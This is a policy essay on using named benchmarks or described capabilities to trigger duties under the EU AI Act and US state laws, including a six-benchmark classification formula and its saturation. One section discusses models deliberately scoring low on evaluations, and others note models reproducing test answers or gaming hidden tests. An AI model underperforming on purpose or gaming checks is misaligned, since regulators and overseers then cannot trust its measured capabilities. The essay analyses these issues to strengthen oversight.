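Supporters of named tests reply, fairly persuasively, that regulators elsewhere don't demand as strict a causal theory. Drug regulators approve some medicines whose mechanism nobody fully understands, because a trial measures the outcome in people similar to the later patients. The age limit for pilots that Diver examined also relied on a statistical pattern, and did not need to explain why any particular pilot would crash. On this view, a test needs a reliable correlation in conditions similar to real use. Facial recognition tests can come close to that, but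 benchmarks for general-purpose models often cannot, since people will use the models in ways that no tester thought to sample.

The reply is stronger for tests of ability than for tests of good behaviour. If a model finds and exploits a flaw in a realistic computer system, it has shown that it can do so, and no theory is needed to establish this. A failure proves much less, for the reasons Heim and Koessler give, and a success counts for little if the model had memorized the answers. *Beyond Benchmarks* is most persuasive against using a score to certify that a model is safe, and much less persuasive against using one to decide which models need closer inspection.

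Leaving the test out of the law does not remove the difficulty, because assessors who judge a model against a capability described in words still depend on tests run before release. They can usefully vary their questions and follow up a suspicious answer, but they have no causal theory either. A named test at least lets critics examine the method before anyone relies on it. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of research on the weaknesses of AI tests, calls for benchmarks to meet the same demands for transparency, fairness and explainability as the systems they measure. Outsiders can more easily check whether a test meets those demands if the law names it than if an assessor chooses it in private.

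However, relying on high scores alone gives up some of the certainty that made named tests attractive. A developer whose model passes the score knows that it has extra duties, but one whose model falls short still does not know whether it is exempt, which is what a start-up without lawyers most wanted to know. A legislature can restore the certainty by exempting every model below the score, but the law would then miss some dangerous models. Adding more tests should reduce that number, and one proposal for the EU's AI Act combines six benchmarks to classify models.

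## A worked proposal: six benchmarks for the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on models with "high impact capabilities" but names no test for them. In *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) suggest a formula that combines a model's scores on several public benchmarks into one number, which the regulator would compare with a reference model's.

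The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, published Hobbhahn and colleagues' work on October 10, 2025. The work is expert advice, not Commission policy. The authors leave open whether their method is suitable for classifying models under the Act and describe their worked example as a proof of concept with many known failures.

### Choosing the tests

Hobbhahn and colleagues set five criteria for a benchmark. Researchers should generally accept it, as shown, for example, by more than 100 citations or by developers reporting it when they launch a model. It should measure general ability or add a skill that the other tests miss. It must not be saturated, which they define as the three best models scoring within one percentage point of the maximum. Its questions should be public, at least if developers have to test their own models. It should also take little money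 and labor, and they suggest a limit of about $1,000 per run and three days of one skilled person's time.

The proposal uses six benchmarks. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU, with ten possible answers to each question instead of four. GPQA Diamond has 198 science questions, and MATH level 5 is the hardest tier of the MATH problems. HumanEval has short programming exercises. SWE-bench Verified asks a model to repair real faults in open-source software without seeing the tests used to check the repair. MLE-bench covers machine-learning engineering. On the last two, the model works as an agent, using tools over many steps. This is expensive, so the proposal is to run only part of each, for instance 50 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

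### From several scores to one number

The worked example uses only the first four benchmarks. The authors ran 33 models on them and put the results in a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark. They then applied principal component analysis, a statistical method that summarizes many related measurements in a few numbers.

The method starts by rescaling the columns so that all have the same average and spread. Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on the others, so most of the differences between models lie along a single line running from generally weak to generally strong. The analysis finds that line by looking for the weighted sum of the four scores that spreads the models out most. In this table the first such sum accounts for 69 percent of the variation, and the next two for 18 and 6 percent. The authors interpret the first as general capability. With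 each result written as a fraction (P for MMLU-Pro, G for GPQA Diamond, M for MATH level 5 and H for HumanEval), it is:

Score = 2.60P + 3.27G + 2.30M + 1.98H − 5.25

Once the columns share a scale, the four benchmarks have nearly equal weights, between 23 and 26 percent each. The coefficients differ more because models' raw scores are closer together on some tests than on others. Ten extra percentage points add 0.33 to the total on GPQA Diamond, where the scores are close together, and 0.20 on HumanEval. The constant makes the average model in the table score zero.

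The proposal sets the cut-off at the score of its reference model, OpenAI's GPT-4o. The table below shows how that score is calculated, along with the score of Qwen2.5-72B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba that scores slightly higher.

| Benchmark | Weight | GPT-4o's result | Adds | Qwen2.5-72B's result | Adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 2.60 | 0.735 | 1.911 | 0.714 | 1.856 |
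| GPQA Diamond | 3.27 | 0.439 | 1.436 | 0.449 | 1.468 |
| MATH level 5 | 2.30 | 0.476 | 1.095 | 0.603 | 1.387 |
| HumanEval | 1.98 | 0.902 | 1.786 | 0.823 | 1.630 |
| Constant | | | −5.25 | | −5.25 |
| Total | | | 0.98 | | 1.09 |

The published totals, 0.993 and 1.108, are slightly higher because the authors calculated them before rounding the weights. Eight of the other 32 models scored above GPT-4o.

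The authors acknowledge that their choice of GPT-4o was arbitrary. They leave the actual choice to the enforcement authority because it depends on law and policy as well as measurement. They thought that by July 2025 OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 would have been more realistic. The formula can therefore rank models, but it cannot determine how capable a model must be to warrant extra duties.

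They also offer a simpler version in which each benchmark counts for a quarter, or for whatever share the authority prefers. On a plain average, GPT-4o gets 63.8 percent and Qwen2.5-72B gets 64.7, so the order is the same. A legislature would probably find the average easier to defend, because people can check it without understanding principal component analysis.

### Seven questions out of 198

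Qwen2.5-72B was 0.115 above the published cut-off. Dividing that by the GPQA Diamond weight of 3.27 gives about 3.5 percentage points of accuracy, or 7 of the 198 questions, so seven more wrong answers would have put the model below the cut-off. Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral, was 0.051 below the cut-off and needed only four more correct answers to cross it.

Differences of that size arise easily. Epoch AI puts the standard error of its own GPQA runs at around 2 to 3 percent. Results also differ between evaluators. Hobbhahn and colleagues recorded 43.9 percent for GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond, slightly less than for the smaller GPT-4o mini. Epoch AI measured 49 percent for one release of GPT-4o, and Vals AI, a company that tests models, lists 50 and 54 percent for two others on its *GPQA Diamond* leaderboard. The gap is far wider for OpenAI's o1-preview, which scored 72 percent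 in the study's table and 50 percent in Epoch AI's.

If the regulator had used 49 percent for GPT-4o and changed nothing else, the cut-off would have risen to about 1.16 and Qwen2.5-72B would have been exempt. A rule of this kind must therefore specify who measures the reference model and who measures the new one, and both measurements should use the same software and settings.

The authors disturbed the data and recalculated their ranking to test how stable it was. They compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings put every pair of models in the same order and −1 if they put every pair in the opposite order.

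| Change to the data | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|
| Random noise with a standard deviation of 2.5 points | 0.97 |
| Random noise with a standard deviation of 5 points | 0.91 |
| One benchmark removed | 0.91 to 0.93 |
| Two benchmarks removed | 0.80 to 0.88 |
| 20 of the 33 models removed (average of 100 draws) | 0.98 |
| 30 of the 33 models removed (average of 100 draws) | 0.81 |

For noise of 10 points, they give two values, 0.72 and 0.82, without explaining which is right. They conclude that the method is robust enough for all practical purposes.

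That conclusion is fair for the ranking as a whole, but less so for the cut-off. The 33 models form 528 pairs, and a tau of 0.97 means that 9 of those pairs changed places. Most pairs were unlikely to, because they match a leading model with a much weaker one. The legal result depends on the few models near the cut-off. By the formula, independent noise of 2.5 points on each benchmark gives the total a standard deviation of about 0.13, which is more than Qwen2.5-72B's lead. If the cut-off were held fixed, that model would fall below it nearly one time in five.

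A regulator could deal with this by treating a band around the cut-off as undecided and looking more closely at any model inside it. Only the handful of models in the band would lose some certainty.

### Scores that measured the test

DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, scored −2.658 and came third from last. It ranked so low because it kept running out of tokens, the units of text a model reads and writes, before it submitted an answer, not because it was less capable than models a tenth of its size. It scored 7 percent on GPQA Diamond, far below the 25 percent expected from random guessing on questions with four options.

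The paper points out this case and warns that there may be others. Two more rows look suspicious. QwQ-32B-Preview got 80.5 percent on HumanEval but 2.7 percent on MMLU-Pro, where guessing should get about 10 percent. Llama 2 7B, a small and old model, got 73.3 percent on MATH level 5, marginally more than o1-preview. Statistical estimates fill a few gaps in the table, so this score may be one of those or a marking error. Errors in such rows could also affect the results for other models, because the same table determines the weights and the constant.

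DeepSeek-R1 would also have been exempt under the proposed three-step screening, which is designed to save money. A model that scores under 65 percent on MMLU-Pro, the first step, needs no further tests. The second step is GPQA Diamond and MATH level 5, with thresholds of 40 and 45 percent. Only models that pass both steps take the remaining tests and receive a combined score. The percentages are illustrative.

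The first step removes 19 of the 33 models in the study's table. If a model has to reach both marks in the second step, three more drop out and 11 remain, including GPT-4o and all eight models above it. The screen would therefore have kept 22 models out of the expensive agent tests without changing any result. But DeepSeek-R1 scored 49.9 percent on MMLU-Pro, so it would have stopped at the first step, and no one would have been required to investigate why.

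A fixed protocol is meant to prevent such accidents. Hobbhahn and colleagues propose one in which developers let the model reason before answering, give it no worked examples, use a set level of randomness, and average three runs on every question-and-answer test except MMLU-Pro, which needs only one. But the protocol doesn't set a token allowance, the setting that caused DeepSeek-R1's poor result. They also suggest that the regulator publish ready-made test software, which would help if somebody updated it whenever developers introduced a new kind of model.

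### Preventing deliberate low scores

Hobbhahn and colleagues consider two ways a developer could get a low score on purpose. It could train the model to do badly on the tests, or run the tests in a way that does not bring out what the model can do.

They would ban training on the test questions, whether to raise or lower scores, and rely on statistical analysis and whistleblowers to detect it. The detailed protocol leaves little room for weak elicitation on the question-and-answer tests, though they accept that agent tests leave more. If the regulator gets substantially better results with the methods the developer claims to have used, the regulator's score takes precedence. The regulator could also keep hidden test sets. They also argue that low scores are bad for business, because customers use the same benchmarks to choose a model.

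The commercial argument is a real advantage of general benchmarks, since all companies advertise their models' mathematics and coding ability and none advertises how well its model helps with weapons. The advantage is limited, though, because a company can report two scores. The authors note that the best published MMLU-Pro results mostly came from giving the model 32 worked examples and taking the best of eight attempts. A company near the threshold could publish that result for customers and send the regulator the lower score from the plain protocol, without breaking any rule.

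### A second trigger for harmful behaviour

A model may also be dangerous even if its low score is accurate. One of the three authors addresses this in a companion study for the Joint Research Centre, *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), which is also expert advice. He argues that high capability does not always mean high risk, and that a model behind the frontier might still be willing and able to assist a cyberattack. He proposes a second trigger based on safety benchmarks, which test how a model responds to harmful requests.

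Vanschoren names several existing tests. AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, covers 12 hazards with public and private prompts, and many models fail it more than 10 percent of the time. In OpenAI's MakeMePay, one AI tries to persuade another to hand over money. For loss of control, he cites the time horizon published by the research group METR, which is the length of task that an AI agent can complete half the time. The time horizon measures ability, and its inclusion shows how few tests of harmful tendencies exist for that risk. Vanschoren accepts that most safety benchmarks are immature and cover only some of the risks the Act addresses, and he calls for public money to improve them.

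To control costs, he also proposes testing models in tiers. Every general-purpose model would take the cheap capability tests and some quick tests for manipulation and loss of control. Models that pass a minimum capability level, and models intended for high-risk uses such as medical diagnosis, would also take detailed safety tests. An expert group would set the levels, for which the study gives no formula or scores.

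The second trigger is meant to catch models that are dangerous without being generally strong, but the first tier exempts most of them from the detailed tests. A middling model with unusual knowledge of biology would not be flagged for manipulation or loss of control, and its developer might not intend it for a high-risk use. To catch it, the first tier would need a short biology test too.

### What happened to the six benchmarks

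In both studies, the tests are expected to become outdated. Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend reviewing the benchmarks, thresholds and testing instructions every six months, perhaps with the help of an expert group, and Vanschoren recommends the same for safety benchmarks. If the six months ran from publication in October 2025, the first two reviews would have come in April and October 2026.

HumanEval may have become saturated before the study was published. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 97 percent in the study's own table, and the authors thought it plausible that the test no longer separated the leading models by May 2025. They also suspected that MMLU-Pro was close to saturation, and Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, removed it from its index in January 2026. By then Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview had reached 90.1 percent on it, according to *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence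 Index*.

The same month, Vals AI last updated the page for *MATH 500*, its mathematics test, which is now archived as saturated. The test is a broader selection from the same family of problems as MATH level 5, and the best model scored 96.4 percent on it. GPT-5 scores 98 percent on level 5.

GPQA Diamond took the longest of the question-and-answer tests to saturate. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) called it "clearly saturated" in May. Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped it on September 4. Vals AI has also archived it, with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview in first place at 95.45 percent, or 189 of the 198 questions.

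The ranking near the top of GPQA Diamond had stopped meaning much. Claude Fable 5.1 led Artificial Analysis's overall index in September, yet it came below two of Google's much cheaper Flash models on Vals AI's GPQA Diamond list. The benchmark still would not count as saturated under the study's numerical test, because its three best scores are between 4.5 and 5.3 points below the maximum. The study's rules let the regulator lower that maximum where a test contains wrong or unanswerable questions, and a regulator would have had to do so to retire GPQA Diamond.

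SWE-bench Verified had a more serious fault. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that it would stop reporting scores on the benchmark, eighteen months after releasing it. OpenAI had asked software engineers to review 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least 59.4 percent of them, or about 82 tasks, had material flaws, mostly because the hidden tests required a specific way of writing the code or checked for features that the task never mentioned. Those 82 tasks make up 16 percent of the benchmark, so a random sample of 50, like the subset that Hobbhahn and colleagues suggested, would contain about eight flawed tasks.

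OpenAI also found that models had seen the answers. It used GPT-5 to question three leading models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the tasks. For some tasks, each model could reproduce the original human-written fix or exact details of the problem description. The top score at the time was 80.9 percent.

Developers have since gone well beyond that. Digital Applied (2026), drawing on Anthropic's system card, reports that Claude Fable 5 solved 475 of the 500 tasks, or 95 percent. OpenAI's audit had faulted 82 tasks as extremely difficult or impossible, leaving 418, so the model must have solved at least 57 of the faulted ones. It may have been good at guessing what the hidden tests wanted, or it may have seen the answers in training, and a regulator could not tell which from the score alone.

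OpenAI advised other developers to switch to a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30 percent of those tasks were also broken, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. A regulator who had followed OpenAI's advice at the first six-monthly review would have needed another replacement soon afterwards.

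No one seems to have formally retired MLE-bench so far, but Hobbhahn and colleagues reported no scores on it, so there is no baseline for measuring its decline.

Within a year of publication, at least four of the six tests were thus no longer useful for comparing the best models. Saturation matters so much here because the Act's definition refers to the most advanced models, so the cut-off has to rise as they improve, into the range where scores bunch together. If the law instead covered every model at least as good as GPT-4o, GPQA Diamond would still work, since a test that the best models have nearly mastered can still identify weak ones. Contamination would harm either kind of rule, because it can also raise a weak model's score above a fixed cut-off.

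The criteria themselves probably shortened the tests' useful lives, because the questions, and often the answers, from public and widely accepted benchmarks end up in training data. Artificial Analysis responded by raising the weight of private test sets in its index from 20 to 40 percent. It can do that immediately because no company's legal duties depend on its ranking. If a regulator did the same, developers could no longer calculate their own scores, and letting them do so was the main attraction of a published formula.

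Ganhotra (2026) suggests in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that anyone who publishes a ranking should also publish an audit trail, including the results of checks for errors and leaked answers, and a second score on any cleaner subset of the questions. This remedy could also work for a regulator. With a second score, the regulator might have noticed sooner that SWE-bench Verified was failing, but it would still have had to find another test.

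## The case for defining the capability and leaving the test open

If the EU had written Hobbhahn and colleagues' six benchmarks into the AI Act in October 2025, it would have needed to replace at least four of them within a year. The Act describes a level of capability and names no test, so its wording did not have to change when those benchmarks became less useful. Supporters of open wording value this durability, but their main argument is that legal duties should depend on the danger itself.

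*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, argues that definitions built on layers of proxies, such as compute thresholds, tend to drift from their purpose. A score on a named test is a proxy too. Suppose a law aimed at biological weapons names a set of written questions on laboratory troubleshooting. A model that answers them poorly might still be able to guide a novice through an experiment by looking at photographs of each step. The law would not cover that model, but a law covering any model that gives novices serious help would. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) notes that MMLU, GPQA and other well-known benchmarks mainly measure knowledge and reasoning, while the EU's rules address risks that also depend on a model's tendencies and the setting in which people use it.

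Open wording also lets assessors adopt a better test as soon as one appears. American export controls on supercomputers show what can happen when a rule fixes the measure. In the 1990s the rules defined a supercomputer by its theoretical maximum number of operations per second. Ordinary computers soon caught up, and the Clinton administration had to revise the figure repeatedly. Eventually the measure itself became obsolete, and for several years the controls were ineffective at best. An American agency that wants to amend a regulation normally has to publish a proposal and respond to public comments, which takes from several months to several years, and a benchmark may be obsolete by then.

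If a law doesn't name a test, developers don't know which questions an assessor will ask, so they can't train a model to score just below a threshold on them. But this advantage exists only if someone other than the developer chooses the test, and several of the laws below leave that choice to the developer.

Finally, legislators can reasonably conclude that nobody should release a model that makes mass killing easier unless strong safeguards are in place. But they are badly placed to judge whether a score of 60 percent on a question set shows that a model has reached that point, or whether a trial with forty volunteers is large enough to tell. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* suggests that general descriptions of capability are more typical of statutes, and that exact criteria may suit regulations better, especially if the criteria need frequent updating.

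Leaving the test open creates uncertainty, because whether a model performs highly at tasks that "pose a serious risk to security" is a matter of judgement. In the United States, a court may refuse to enforce a law too vague for a firm to follow. In *Scoping and Definitions Comments*, on the draft of California's expert report, Arnold and Bernardo (2025) say capability evaluations are better proxies for risk than compute and more adaptable to future developments, though harder to measure and define. They recommend adding such evaluations to a compute threshold.

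### The EU AI Act

Article 3(64) of the EU AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so the required level rises whenever a developer releases a stronger one, without the Commission having to act.

This keeps the law focused on the most advanced models, but older models can still be dangerous. A model that could help a novice with a biological weapon in 2026 could still do so in 2028. By then newer models might be far more capable, and under the Article's wording the older model would no longer have high-impact capabilities. Article 3(65) ties systemic risk to those capabilities, so a danger that many older models share could arguably fall outside the definition. A defender of the Act could answer that one more model with a widely available ability adds little risk. That holds if the ability is available to anyone, but not if the older models were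 safe only because their developers had to protect them.

Article 51 provides two ways to place a model in the systemic-risk class. An assessment can find that the model has high-impact capabilities, which the law presumes if training used more than 10^25 operations. The European Commission can also decide that a model below that threshold has equivalent capabilities or impact.

The Commission must consider seven criteria in Annex XIII of the Act when making such a decision, including the number of parameters (the internal values that a model adjusts in training), the size and quality of the training data, results on benchmarks and other evaluations, and the number of users. None of the criteria has a fixed weight or a passing score. The Commission's guidance on AI agents says that a model's autonomy or its use of tools can be decisive, and a total of question-and-answer scores would not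 reflect either.

The Commission can act on its own initiative or after a warning from a scientific panel. ERA Portal Austria's *Commission sets up expert bodies to strengthen AI Act enforcement* (2026) reports that the Commission has appointed 60 independent experts to this panel for two-year terms, and that their subjects include model classification and evaluation methods. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 90*, the panel can send the Commission's AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model meets the conditions of Article 51. The Commission's procedural rules require at least a simple majority of the panel to support an alert, because it can have serious consequences for a company.

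Article 51 also tells the Commission to amend the thresholds, and to supplement the benchmarks and indicators, when technical progress makes this necessary. As of 27 July 2026, the text still had the original compute figure. A year earlier, the experts who led the drafting of the Code of Practice, which sets out a way to comply with the Act, had asked for changes. In a statement that appears with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they said they wrote the Code assuming that only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties. They warned that hundreds of models might pass 10^25 operations within a few years, and urged the Commission to update the threshold, speed up challenges to the presumption and explore thresholds that take account of capability.

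Until the Commission settles on benchmarks, or on a formula like Hobbhahn and colleagues', the compute figure is the only number in Article 51 that developers can check their models against. At this first stage, the Act therefore gives developers a definite number while keeping a more flexible description of the capability for later use.

Once a model is in the class, Article 55 requires its provider to evaluate it with methods that reflect the state of the art. This requirement changes as evaluation methods improve, much as the comparison in Article 3(64) changes as models improve. The Code of Practice defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond best practice. A developer that relied on HumanEval to measure programming ability in late 2026 would struggle to meet that standard, even though no official has removed HumanEval from a list of accepted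 benchmarks.

### Tiers that developers define for themselves

The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is voluntary. A company that signs it can use it to demonstrate compliance with Article 55, though under the Code, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people.

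The signatory divides each of these risks into tiers of danger. The tiers must be measurable and describe what a model can do, although they may also take account of its tendencies or of risk estimates. At least one tier must lie above the model's present level, and the signatory must estimate when it expects to reach the next one. It must also say which safeguards each tier requires and explain why its use of the tiers keeps the risk acceptable. It applies the tiers with a safety margin, which allows for problems such as tests that fail to bring out a model's full abilities, and it may release the model only if it finds the risks acceptable.

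As a hypothetical example, a tier for biological weapons might begin when people with a year of university biology can complete a harmless stand-in procedure with the model's help as often as trained technicians can without it. A company can measure this by running a trial, and it could run a better trial the next year without changing the tier. The Code lists benchmarks, red-teaming, trials with people and simulations as possible methods and prescribes none of them. It also doesn't plainly forbid a company from defining a tier by a score on one particular question set, so each company faces the same choice between a named test and a described capability in its own framework.

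The Code regulates the quality of the tests. Evaluations must be reproducible, and their results must be sound within the test and informative about behaviour outside it. Evaluators must draw out the model's capabilities at least as well as likely misusers could, so a company can't assess the risk from skilled hackers with a single plain prompt. Evaluators must also have enough time, and the Code suggests at least 20 working days in most cases. The company's report to the AI Office must include all results that matter for understanding the risks, with at least five randomly chosen samples from each relevant evaluation. These requirements give officials grounds to reject a poor test even though the law doesn't specify which tests to use.

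One part of the Code makes a company's duties depend on benchmark scores, again without naming the benchmarks. A signatory may skip outside evaluation for a particular risk if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with one that has already been through the process. Among other conditions, the new model must score no higher than the old one, within a negligible margin of error, on all relevant "light-weight benchmarks" that are at least state of the art.

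The company decides which benchmarks are relevant, and choosing fewer makes the exemption easier to get. If two models are equally capable and their scores differ only by chance, then with no margin for error the new model has an even chance of scoring at or below the old one on a single benchmark. On five benchmarks with independent errors, its chance of doing so on all of them is 1 in 32. A company that wants the exemption has a reason to define relevance narrowly. The other conditions limit this somewhat, since the company must not know of any difference between the models that could materially raise the risk, and must justify the comparison to the AI Office.

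### Descriptions and numbers in American law

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, since revoked, combined a description of dangerous capabilities with a numerical threshold. The description covered models that performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, even if the developer had added safeguards to stop users from exploiting those capabilities. The order required the Department of Commerce to set technical conditions for reporting based on this description and to update them regularly. Until then, the reporting duties applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. A company could therefore find out from its own records whether it had to report, and officials could use the description to decide which models the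 technical conditions should cover.

California's legislators came closer to writing benchmarks into the definition. SB 1047, a 2024 bill, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The version the state Senate passed in May 2024 also covered any model trained with enough compute that it could reasonably be expected to perform as well as a model trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024. Assessors were to judge this by "benchmarks commonly used" to measure the general performance of leading models. Unlike the EU's definition, the clause fixed the required ability at its 2024 level, so the compute needed to qualify would fall as training became more efficient. On Ho's best guess about training efficiency, the clause would have covered models trained with about 10^24 operations by 2026.

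The clause would have been hard to apply, even with well-chosen benchmarks. Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* identifies Grok 3, released in February 2025, as the first model to pass 10^26 operations. Since no such model was released in 2024, assessors would have had to guess how one would have scored before comparing new models with it.

After critics objected that the bill would stifle innovation, the State Assembly amended it repeatedly. The final version replaced the benchmark clause with a cost floor, so a model had to exceed the compute threshold and also cost more than $100 million to train. As a result, the bill no longer covered capable models that used little compute, and it also excluded cheap models that used a lot. A state agency could have adjusted the compute figure starting in 2027, but changing the cost floor would have required a new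 statute. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill.

SB 53, which Newsom signed on September 29, 2025 (Morrison Foerster, 2025), avoids the problem by naming neither a benchmark nor a required level of ability. Its strictest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which must publish a safety framework and update it every year. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the framework must disclose how the company defines and assesses its thresholds for catastrophic risk. The company therefore decides what evidence would show that a model could contribute to a catastrophe, as the statute defines it. The state also reviews the statute's definitions every year, which Maldonado contrasts with the EU, where the Commission can change the thresholds itself.

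New York replaced its original definition with California's. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025) describes the original RAISE Act as requiring a training cost above $100 million as well as 10^26 operations. The original also covered distilled models. The governor signed the act in December 2025 and a substantial amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment removed the cost test and the rule on distilled models, so a small model that gains a large one's abilities through distillation is now covered only if its own training passes the compute figure.

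New York's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on January 1, 2027. Large developers must publish a framework describing the thresholds they use to identify models with potentially catastrophic capabilities, and must review it at least once a year. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can write rules to implement the law and, starting in 2028, will recommend changes to the law in yearly reports.

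Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which also takes effect on January 1, 2027. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that this law also has developers describe their own thresholds, but is the first in the country to require independent audits. A draft federal bill in the House uses the same compute definition as the three states. Maldonado would prefer Congress to ask the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation for a definition based on dangerous capabilities, with a process for updating it regularly.

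### Do the companies write their own rule?

All these arrangements invite the objection that companies are setting the rules they have to follow. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, says that the AI Office must enforce definitions "it has little power over" and cannot easily compare. Lena's example is OpenAI's testing of GPT-6 Astra, which counted refusals as successes on the assumption that the model could do whatever it declined to do. Lena accepts that the choice is defensible, but points out that it expresses a preference for one kind of error over another and that the published report does not distinguish it from a technical decision.

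Such a choice can decide whether a model crosses a threshold. Suppose a model completes 30 of 100 dangerous tasks, fails at 20 and refuses 50. Counting refusals as successes gives a score of 80, and counting them as failures gives 30. If the company's tier begins at 60, that tier's safeguards apply only if refusals count as successes. The Code leans towards caution. It calls for companies to give evaluators access to versions with the fewest safeguards, and enough resources to detect refusals that artificially lower the estimate, but it does not prescribe a way to count them.

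CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, accepts that companies choose how much risk to take. It argues that because they must define their tiers in advance, they cannot adjust their tolerance just before a release. This is partly right, since a company that wrote down its threshold a year ago cannot quietly decide that a worrying result is acceptable. But it can still amend the framework, and the laws differ in how soon others find out about the change and what happens next.

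| | EU Act and Code | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of a changed framework | To the AI Office within 5 business days | To the public within 30 days | To the public within 30 days | To the public within 30 days |
| Outside checks | Independent evaluation, with exceptions | Developer describes its use of third parties | Developer describes its use of third parties | Yearly independent audit from 2028 |
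| Maximum penalty | 3% of global turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

In New York a company could raise a threshold, release a model the next day and publish the change up to 30 days later. An attentive reader might notice the change earlier from the risk assessment summary in the report the company must publish at release. The EU Code gives officials more warning of a new framework, because a company must confirm it at least two weeks before placing the model on the market.

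New York can fine a large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework", which makes a voluntary promise binding. It also rewards companies that promise little, because a vague threshold is almost impossible to break, unlike a precise one. Critics have already filed a complaint under SB 53 over whether a developer kept to its framework. The Code reduces the incentive to be vague by requiring measurable tiers and a justification for them, whereas the New York statute requires only a detailed description.

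Outside evaluators are a partial remedy. The Code requires them to be financially, operationally and managerially independent of the company. If a company looks for qualified evaluators early enough and finds none, it may go ahead without them as long as it allows for the extra uncertainty. Illinois makes no such exception for its auditors, but according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, they check compliance with the statute. The statute lets the company set the level of the threshold, so an audit could probably confirm that a developer had faithfully applied a threshold that was far too high.

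The objection is therefore much stronger against the American laws than against the EU's. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models itself and restrict their access to the market (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It must hear a company's evidence before imposing a fine, but it does not have to accept the company's tiers as adequate. The three states can punish a company for false statements, missing documents or broken promises, but none of the duties described here lets an official reject a threshold because it is too high. The state laws require transparency, as the full title of SB 53 indicates, and do not set safety standards.

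Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office maintain a public list of the points in a model's development at which companies make such value judgements. Each company would have to record its decision at every point and the principles behind it. Officials could then see, for example, which companies count refusals as failures, and ask the outliers for their reasons. The list would not prescribe any decisions, so companies would still set their own thresholds, but they would have to justify them in light of their rivals' choices.

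A regulator could go further and write the tiers itself while leaving the tests open. The argument for open tests doesn't require developers to decide how much danger is acceptable. They probably came to make both decisions because they had the expertise. A regulator would need enough skilled staff to take over the thresholds. The Code's drafters thought the AI Office's safety unit should grow to 100 people, and they complained that nobody there was responsible for following developments at the frontier.

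## How developers turn capability definitions into evaluations

Whoever sets the capability tiers, developers currently do most of the work of deciding what evidence would show that a model has reached one. They publish the results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. A typical starting point is a threshold in Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which covers models that can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use a chemical or biological weapon with catastrophic potential.

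### From a sentence to a verdict

Developers start with a threat model, which describes who might cause the harm, with what resources and by what route. Companies usually build one with outside specialists, using historical cases and forecasts of what models will be able to do, according to *Frontier Capability Assessments* by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers.

The specialists then look for bottlenecks, the steps at which an attacker would most likely fail. Suppose, using invented figures, that a novice must complete five steps and has an 80 percent chance at each of the first four but a 5 percent chance at the fifth, hands-on laboratory work. The chance of completing all five is about 2 percent. A model that guaranteed success at the four easier steps would raise it only to 5 percent, but one that raised the chance at the hard step to 80 percent would raise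 it to 33 percent. Testing a model on the easy steps would therefore reveal little about the danger, even if it did well.

Next, the developer needs safe tasks that stand in for the bottlenecks, and a score on each that would be cause for concern. Anthropic uses three automated tests for its novice threshold. The table gives the results for Claude Mythos 5.1 from the September 2026 system card.

| Test | What the model must do | Cut-off | Result |
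|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form virology, two tasks | Plan a complete process for acquiring a pathogen | Above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.87 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Answer virology questions that include images | 0.221, the experts' average | 0.58 |
| DNA screening evasion | Design DNA fragments that pass the checks of companies that make DNA to order | All 5 criteria for all 10 pathogens, by at least one method | All 5 criteria for 1 pathogen |

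A model that cannot answer questions about failed experiments is unlikely to coach a novice through one, so low scores can rule the capability out, at least provisionally. High scores don't prove that a model has the capability, because the novice still has to do the work. Anthropic concluded only that Mythos 5.1 "may cross" the threshold, but it treats the model as though it does, filtering conversations in real time and guarding the model against theft.

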